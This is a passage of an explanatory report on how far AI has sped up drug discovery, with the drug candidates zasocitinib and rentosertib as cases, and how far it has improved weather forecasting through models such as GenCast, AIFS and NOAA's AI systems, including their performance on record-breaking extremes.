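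This supports Epoch AI's view that predicting whether arbitrary pairs of molecules attach will take longer to solve than the PoseBusters benchmark. However, a biologist checking which of 50 candidates attaches to one protein needs a much less accurate test than someone screening every pair in the body.

### From a target to an approved drug

A drug's target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is meant to affect. One analysis cited by Epoch AI found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new target and the first clinical trials. Trials and approval then take about eight years. The total is about 36 years, although the two figures come from different studies covering different sets of drugs.

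AI has the most time to save before the trials begin:

| Stage | Could AI shorten it? | Could AI make success more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a disease and choosing a target | Yes, by analysing existing data and suggesting experiments | Yes, if it helps find targets that really drive the disease |
| Finding and improving a molecule | Yes, by reducing how many molecules chemists make and test | Yes, by predicting side effects or weak binding |
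| Tests on cells and animals | Partly, if fewer rounds are needed | Yes, by eliminating poor candidates sooner |
| Trials in people | Only slightly, since a year of treatment takes a year | Mainly through better choices earlier on |

Predictions have saved time at the start in some cases. Matthew Higgins, a malaria researcher, had been "battling" for years to work out a protein's structure. When his team combined its experimental model with AlphaFold's prediction, they "could suddenly see how the whole system worked". But scientists also spend part of those 28 years learning what a protein does and whether blocking it would help patients. This may be why Hill and Stein found more basic research on proteins after AlphaFold but no increase so far in early drug development.

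If AI halved the 28 years, the whole process would take 22 years instead of 36. If AI reduced them to a single year, a project that began at the end of 2026 would still reach patients only around 2035.

Higher success rates would help in a different way. About half of drug candidates fail at each of the three phases of trials, so only one in eight gets through (0.5³ = 12.5%). Small improvements at each phase add up:

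| Success rate at each phase | Candidates that pass all three | Candidates needed for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 4.6 |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.9 |

At 60%, companies would get about 73% more drugs from the same number of candidates, but each drug would still spend about eight years in trials and review. Trials account for about half of the industry's research spending, so this higher yield could matter as much as faster discovery.

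The predictions that would help most with trials are among the hardest to make. Drug candidates often fail because they don't work in patients or aren't safe, and a good fit with the target doesn't guarantee effectiveness or safety. Epoch AI found that AI could predict effectiveness and toxicity better than chance, but usually only within a narrow area that experts had prepared. New "virtual cell" models aim to predict how cells respond to drugs, but Stanford HAI says they still need experimental validation.

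The trial process could also change. Companies can update mRNA vaccines each year without repeating the whole approval process, and Epoch AI suggests that AI might help create other treatments that can be updated this way. That would shorten the later stages for new versions, but regulators would first have to approve the underlying method.

### The most advanced candidates

Two drugs show how far AI-designed medicines had come by late 2026. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closer of the two to approval. Takeda acquired it for $4 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Takeda says the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted its application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

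Zasocitinib also did better than deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target. More than 2.5 times as many patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, according to dpa-AFX's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026). AJMC (2026) reports serious adverse events in 3% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on another psoriasis drug and less than 1% on a placebo. Takeda says the trials revealed no new safety problems.

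How much credit AI deserves is less clear. World Pharma Today's *AI crafted pill succeeds trials of plaque psoriasis patients* says zasocitinib was "developed using artificial intelligence" but does not explain what the AI did. Scientists already knew the target, so AI can at most have helped find a better molecule for it.

Rentosertib is a stronger test of AI, though it has much less clinical evidence. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to identify the target, the protein TNIK, and another to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. In a 12-week phase 2a trial, patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 mL less, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

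The trial had only 71 patients across four groups, about 18 in each. Its main purpose was to test safety, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all groups. The effect on breathing is promising, but a few unusual patients could have changed the result considerably.

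Insilico skipped the larger phase 2b trial that would normally come next and went straight to phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The company announced the start of phase 3 in July 2026. About 320 patients will take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If recruiting them takes a year, the last patient will finish in the middle of 2028, so approval before 2030 is possible. Skipping the trial saves time, but that was the company's decision rather than a result of its AI, and it leaves the company with less evidence that the expensive final trial will succeed.

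Epoch AI's summary says that AI contributions are unlikely to lead to approved products by 2030. If regulators approve either drug by then, the summary will look too pessimistic. Epoch AI's full argument would still hold, because both drugs were already in trials when it made the forecast, and the AI models that companies have released since did not contribute to them.

### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

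Some studies suggest that AI-designed drugs do better in trials than the industry average. Epoch AI mentions this in a footnote but gives it little weight, partly because such studies include drugs developed with much older AI methods.

Small samples are another problem. If each drug has a 50% chance of passing a phase, at least seven out of ten will pass about 17% of the time by luck. With 40 drugs, a success rate of 70% or more would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. The phase also matters. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a high success rate there is little evidence that the drugs work.

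Fair comparisons also need drugs whose targets are similarly well proven. Zasocitinib had an advantage because deucravacitinib had already shown that blocking the same target helps people with psoriasis. Rentosertib's developers had no such assurance about its target, TNIK. If companies mostly use AI to improve on existing drugs, their success rate could be high even if AI adds little. Companies can also choose which drugs to advertise as AI-designed, and may be less eager to advertise a drug that way after it fails.

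Insilico Medicine's own scientists wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that AI drug discovery was still looking for its "first big win". Approval of zasocitinib might count as one for patients, but rentosertib's phase 3 trial will be a better test of whether AI can choose a good target as well as a good molecule. To find out whether AI raises success rates in general, researchers would need to follow many such drugs from their first trial onwards, including those that companies abandon, and compare them with conventional drugs for the same diseases.

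## Weather: how far can learned models improve on physics?

By 2025, AI had advanced further in weather prediction than in most sciences, partly because forecasts can be checked within days, whereas a drug company's prediction about a molecule may take years to check. Epoch AI found that AI forecasts already matched or beat the best conventional ones from hours to weeks ahead, with improvements of 10–30% for variables such as temperature and wind. It was unsure how much more accurate everyday forecasts could become. It saw more room for improvement by 2030 in calibration (giving probabilities that match how often things happen), in predicting rare events such as hurricanes, and in using new data.

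### Forecasting with equations

In 1950, the first computer forecasts took 24 hours to calculate a single variable one day ahead, on a grid with points 700 km apart. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, describe how weather agencies do it now:

1. Satellites, weather stations, ships, aircraft and balloons collect observations.
2. Software combines the observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody measured anything. Meteorologists call this data assimilation.
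3. A supercomputer applies the equations of fluid motion and heat to this estimate and works forward in small steps.
4. Statistical corrections or more detailed regional models turn the result into local forecasts.

As an example of the third step, suppose the wind blows at 10 metres a second and the air gets 1 °C warmer every 100 km upwind. In ten minutes the air moves 6 km, so the temperature at a fixed point rises by about 0.06 °C. The computer does calculations like this, and far more complicated ones, at every grid point, then starts again from the new values. A 15-day forecast would take 2,160 ten-minute time steps.

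Small errors in the starting estimate grow quickly, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points. The resulting set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain in a town, the chance of rain is roughly 30%. The usual benchmark is the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF runs it four times a day, with 50 forecasts on a 9 km grid and 137 vertical levels (ECMWF, 2025).

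### Learning from past weather

Most learned models contain no equations of motion. During training, the model receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state some hours later. The training software then adjusts the model to reduce the error. With enough examples, the model learns how weather patterns usually develop.

Raw observations make poor training data because they are patchy and instruments have changed over the years. Developers mostly use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that scientists make by running decades of observations through one modern data assimilation system. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, covers the whole globe, and a physics-based model helps fill the gaps between measurements. An AI system trained on ERA5 therefore relies on physics-based modelling, even though the finished system doesn't use that model's equations. Epoch AI concludes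 that AI adds to physics-based models rather than fully replacing them.

Most learned models also need data assimilation every day to supply their starting point, and changes to that starting point can cause forecast errors. After ECMWF began using its own AI model, AIFS, the model started to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff called "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) lists among the causes a new version of its physics-based system, which had changed the soil moisture values that AIFS started from.

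### How GenCast makes a forecast

Earlier AI models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, produced a single forecast and learned by minimising squared error. This rewards a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average shows a weak, blurred storm covering both paths, which matches neither outcome.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that generates separate, realistic possibilities instead. GenCast is a diffusion model, like many image generators. It uses the current weather and the weather 12 hours earlier to refine random noise, over repeated passes, into a plausible change over the next 12 hours. It adds this change to the current weather and repeats the process from the new state. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast. Different noise leads to a different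 forecast, so GenCast can produce an ensemble of any size.

Each GenCast forecast covers more than 80 variables on a grid with points about 28 km apart at the equator. The model was trained on weather data from 1979 to 2018, and only to predict one step ahead. Training took five days on 32 of Google's AI chips. One forecast takes about eight minutes on one chip, so 50 forecasts could be produced in under seven hours on a single chip, or in about eight minutes on 50 chips. Leading conventional systems take hours on a supercomputer.

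### Scoring a range of forecasts

An ensemble predicts a range of temperatures, but only one of them occurs. Researchers usually score ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, define it as

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z*))² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be *z* or lower, and *H*(*z*) is 0 when *z* is below the observed temperature and 1 otherwise.

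Suppose the observed temperature was 20 °C and an ensemble of two forecasts gave 18 °C and 22 °C. Between 18 and 20, *F* is 0.5 and *H* is 0, so the squared difference is 0.25, which adds 0.5 to the score over the two degrees. Between 20 and 22, *F* is still 0.5 but *H* is 1, which adds another 0.5. Below 18 and above 22, *F* and *H* are equal, so the total is 1. A single forecast of 22 °C scores 2, because *F* and *H* differ by 1 between 20 and 22.

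| Forecast | Score if it is 18 °C | Score if it is 20 °C | Score if it is 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C and 22 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 °C | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 °C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 °C and 30 °C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If 18 °C and 22 °C are equally likely, the first forecast scores 1 whatever happens. The single forecasts of 20 °C and 22 °C both average 2. The score therefore rewards giving the true range of possibilities and penalises a range that is too wide, such as 10 °C and 30 °C.

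### How much better GenCast is

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on 2019 weather. They made 1,320 comparisons, each for a single variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). GenCast had a significantly better CRPS in 97.4% of them. Its largest gains were often in the first three to five days, when its CRPS for surface variables was 10–30% lower.

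These results don't include rainfall, because Price and colleagues had too little confidence in ERA5's rainfall data. They also started GenCast from ERA5, which forecasters cannot do because scientists produce a reanalysis after the event. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison for 2022, starting every system from the same ECMWF estimate of the atmosphere. For temperatures over land three days ahead, WeatherGen, the version of GenCast that Google runs for daily forecasts, improved on the physics-based ensemble's CRPS by 17%, and its successor, WeatherNext 2, by 25%.

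A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based forecasts by 14%. Much of GenCast's advantage on temperature may therefore come from fixing errors that forecasters already knew how to reduce. WeatherNext 2 has a clearer lead. ECMWF also improved its ensemble after these tests, halving the grid spacing in 2023.

The tests also show progress on calibration. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the forecasts differ from one another about as much as they typically differ from the real weather. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's temperature forecasts at short lead times had only 65–70% of the spread they needed, which made them overconfident. The AI ensembles were generally well calibrated, and so were ECMWF's forecasts after the statistical correction.

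### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF put a single-forecast version of AIFS into operation in February 2025 and a 51-forecast ensemble in July (ECMWF, 2025). Both run alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF upgraded AIFS and the physics-based system on the same day in May 2026, and the new AIFS also predicts ocean waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* reports that AIFS's medium-range wave forecasts are substantially better than those of the physics-based model.

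In its slides, ECMWF (2026) expects to keep developing its physics-based system together with AIFS, and says that upgrading the physics-based system will very probably require upgrading AIFS too. The rain pox suggests why this would be needed.

The US weather agency, NOAA, deployed three AI-based systems in December 2025. It made the single-forecast system by further training a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, 2025). TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's conventional model, not counting the energy used for training. The second system is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts. In NOAA's early tests, its forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the conventional ensemble's and used 9% of the computing power (ForecastWatch, *NOAA Launches New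 Suite of Weather Models*, 2026).

The third system combines the AI ensemble with 31 physics-based forecasts. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that this combination consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles in initial testing. If further testing confirms this, physics-based models will be worth running even where AI is more accurate on average, because the two kinds of model make different mistakes.

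AI models are good at predicting where a tropical cyclone will go, and NOAA lists better track guidance among the benefits of its new systems. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found AI models persistently underestimate how strong cyclones will become. Coarse grids are probably part of the reason. A cyclone follows winds that extend over hundreds of kilometres, but its strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, which a 28 km grid represents badly. People deciding whether to leave their homes need to know both the track and the strength.

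### From observations straight to a forecast

Vaughan and colleagues tried to remove daily forecasting's remaining dependence on physics. Their system, Aardvark Weather, has three parts. The first estimates the current state of the atmosphere directly from observations, without starting from an earlier forecast. The second predicts the weather 24 hours ahead and is applied repeatedly to forecast later days. The third turns the global forecast into temperatures and wind speeds at individual weather stations.

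Aardvark uses only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems and a thousandth of the computing power, but it roughly matched or beat NOAA's conventional model on most of the main variables. It generally beat ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast only at longer lead times, such as from day seven for surface winds. It did worse than both models at predicting the pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere that steer the weather. Its grid is also coarse, with points about 157 km apart.

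Early in 2024, one expert thought such a system was "probably many years in the future". Aardvark can run without a physics-based model, but its training depended on one. Many instruments have short records, so Vaughan and colleagues first trained it on ERA5, which is produced using a physics-based model, and then adjusted it using observations.

More observations could reduce this dependence further. A weather researcher told Epoch AI that better data could lead to an "observation-driven approach" to forecasting. AI can do little about the practical problems of collecting that data. Some field instruments upload their readings only every few weeks, which is fine for research but too late for the next day's forecast. New networks also need funding, cooperation between institutions and sometimes permission to install equipment.

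### Heat that no model has seen

A record-breaking heatwave is a hard test for a model that learned from past weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast and two other AI models that make single forecasts with ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. It uses every case in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind exceeded the local record for that month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, though one heatwave can set many records at neighbouring points.

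The AI models were mostly better over all days but worse on records at nearly every lead time. They predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang says in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave as if they had an "implicit ceiling". His co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events, according to KIT (2026), Zhang's university in Karlsruhe.

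Several researchers have since argued that the comparison was unfair. If the record is 41 °C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, a perfect forecast of the average is 40 °C, which is 2 °C too low whenever the record is broken. A forecaster who always says 42 °C will look perfect if researchers check only record-breaking days, even though half of the warnings are false alarms. Zhang and colleagues knew about the false-alarm problem and also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and ECMWF's model still did better. But the AI models were still predicting averages, while ECMWF's forecast was one possible course of the weather.

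Wessel and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ensembles. They checked how often a heat record in 2022 was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. They also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 if the record fell, 0 if it didn't):

| Forecasts | Heat records hotter than every forecast | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead |
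|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 39–45% | – |
| The same, with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The AI ensembles missed far fewer records than the uncorrected physics-based one, and measurements from weather stations supported the result. But Wessel and colleagues counted records relative to 1979–2017, and WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" may have been no hotter than temperatures in its training data.

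Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on weather in 2022 that broke the records for 1979–2021, and so was more extreme than anything in the training data for that place and month. The AI ensembles still beat ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage grew as heat records became more extreme, but for wind it shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times.

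The choice of reference data makes these results harder to interpret. Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted too many of the most extreme ones. Among other differences, the first study took ECMWF's operational estimates as the truth, while the second mainly used ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that changing the reference can reverse the ranking of single-forecast models.

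Zhang and Tobias Biegert, who had disagreed about extremes in earlier studies, later collaborated on a comparison. Biegert and colleagues found that AI models making single forecasts tend to miss extremes, while ECMWF's model tends to give false alarms, so the ranking depends on how heavily a score penalises each kind of mistake. The AI models' main problem was poor calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that when every model was statistically recalibrated in the same way, the AI forecasts were usually more informative about extremes.

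AI models can therefore warn of heat beyond anything in their training data, but a single AI forecast may badly understate how hot it could get. The newer studies of ensembles cover only temperature and wind in 2022, so they don't show how well ensembles predict record floods. Epoch AI's forecast that predictions of rare events will improve by 2030 already looks right for heat, but it is less certain for wind and hurricane strength.

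### Automating forecasts is not automating research

Supercomputers were already calculating forecasts without human help before GenCast, so a better forecasting program automates little of a weather researcher's work. People chose GenCast's training data, designed the model and decided how to test it, and ECMWF staff traced the causes of the rain pox.

General-purpose agents could do some of this, but tests in Earth science have mostly measured data analysis. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark of 140 questions about satellite and other Earth observations. Agents answered 33% correctly, and their code failed 58% of the time. In a different test, ClimateAgent, a system built for climate analysis, completed all 85 tasks and scored 8.32 for quality, compared with 3.26 for GPT-5. These results are from 2025, and completing an assigned analysis doesn't show that an agent can improve a forecasting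 model.

Building weather models should suit agents quite well. Training GenCast took the equivalent of one chip running for 160 days, and smaller versions need less, so an agent could try many designs. It could also score each one automatically on past weather. Agents have done best in AI research under these conditions.

The dispute about records shows which decisions people would still have to make. An agent told to lower the average CRPS could produce a model that is slightly better on ordinary days but worse in windstorms, because storms are rare and hardly affect the average. Somebody has to decide how much a missed storm matters compared with a false alarm, and which data to treat as the truth. The researchers who study these questions only partly agree.

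### What a better forecast is worth

According to a study cited by Epoch AI, improvements in hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020, or roughly $5 billion a year. Other estimates put the value of existing forecasts in the UK at tens of billions of dollars for the public and about as much for businesses. Epoch AI suggests the worldwide total could be hundreds of billions. These figures include the value of forecasts that predate AI, so they measure the value of forecasting in general rather than AI's contribution.

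A forecast has value only if it changes what somebody does. Price and colleagues use a simple model of how people act on forecasts. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on preparations that would prevent a $20 million loss in a heatwave. It should prepare whenever the chance of a heatwave is above 5%. If three of 50 forecasts predict one, the chance is 6% and the expected loss without preparation is $1.2 million, so the city should prepare.

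Price and colleagues measured the value of forecasts of heat that occurs about once in seven years, on a scale from 0, for relying on historical averages, to 1, for a perfect forecast. GenCast scored 1.9 times as high as ECMWF's ensemble. This assumes that everyone acts optimally on the forecast probabilities, which real decision-makers often don't.

At a 6% chance, 94 out of 100 preparations will be unnecessary. A city official who follows the forecast correctly will therefore look wrong most of the time, and may stop acting on it after a few false alarms. Better calibration helps only if officials are allowed to make these unnecessary preparations. They also need to agree in advance which action to take at each probability, because there is little time to argue once a storm has formed.

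Countries with small weather services may have the most to gain. In West Africa and the Pacific, many agencies cannot run detailed regional models, and they forecast only a few days ahead. Aardvark's forecasts for individual weather stations are useful up to ten days ahead and need little computing power. A ten-day warning gives a farmer time to harvest early or a hospital time to order supplies, if the local agency can get the warning to them and they can afford to act on it.
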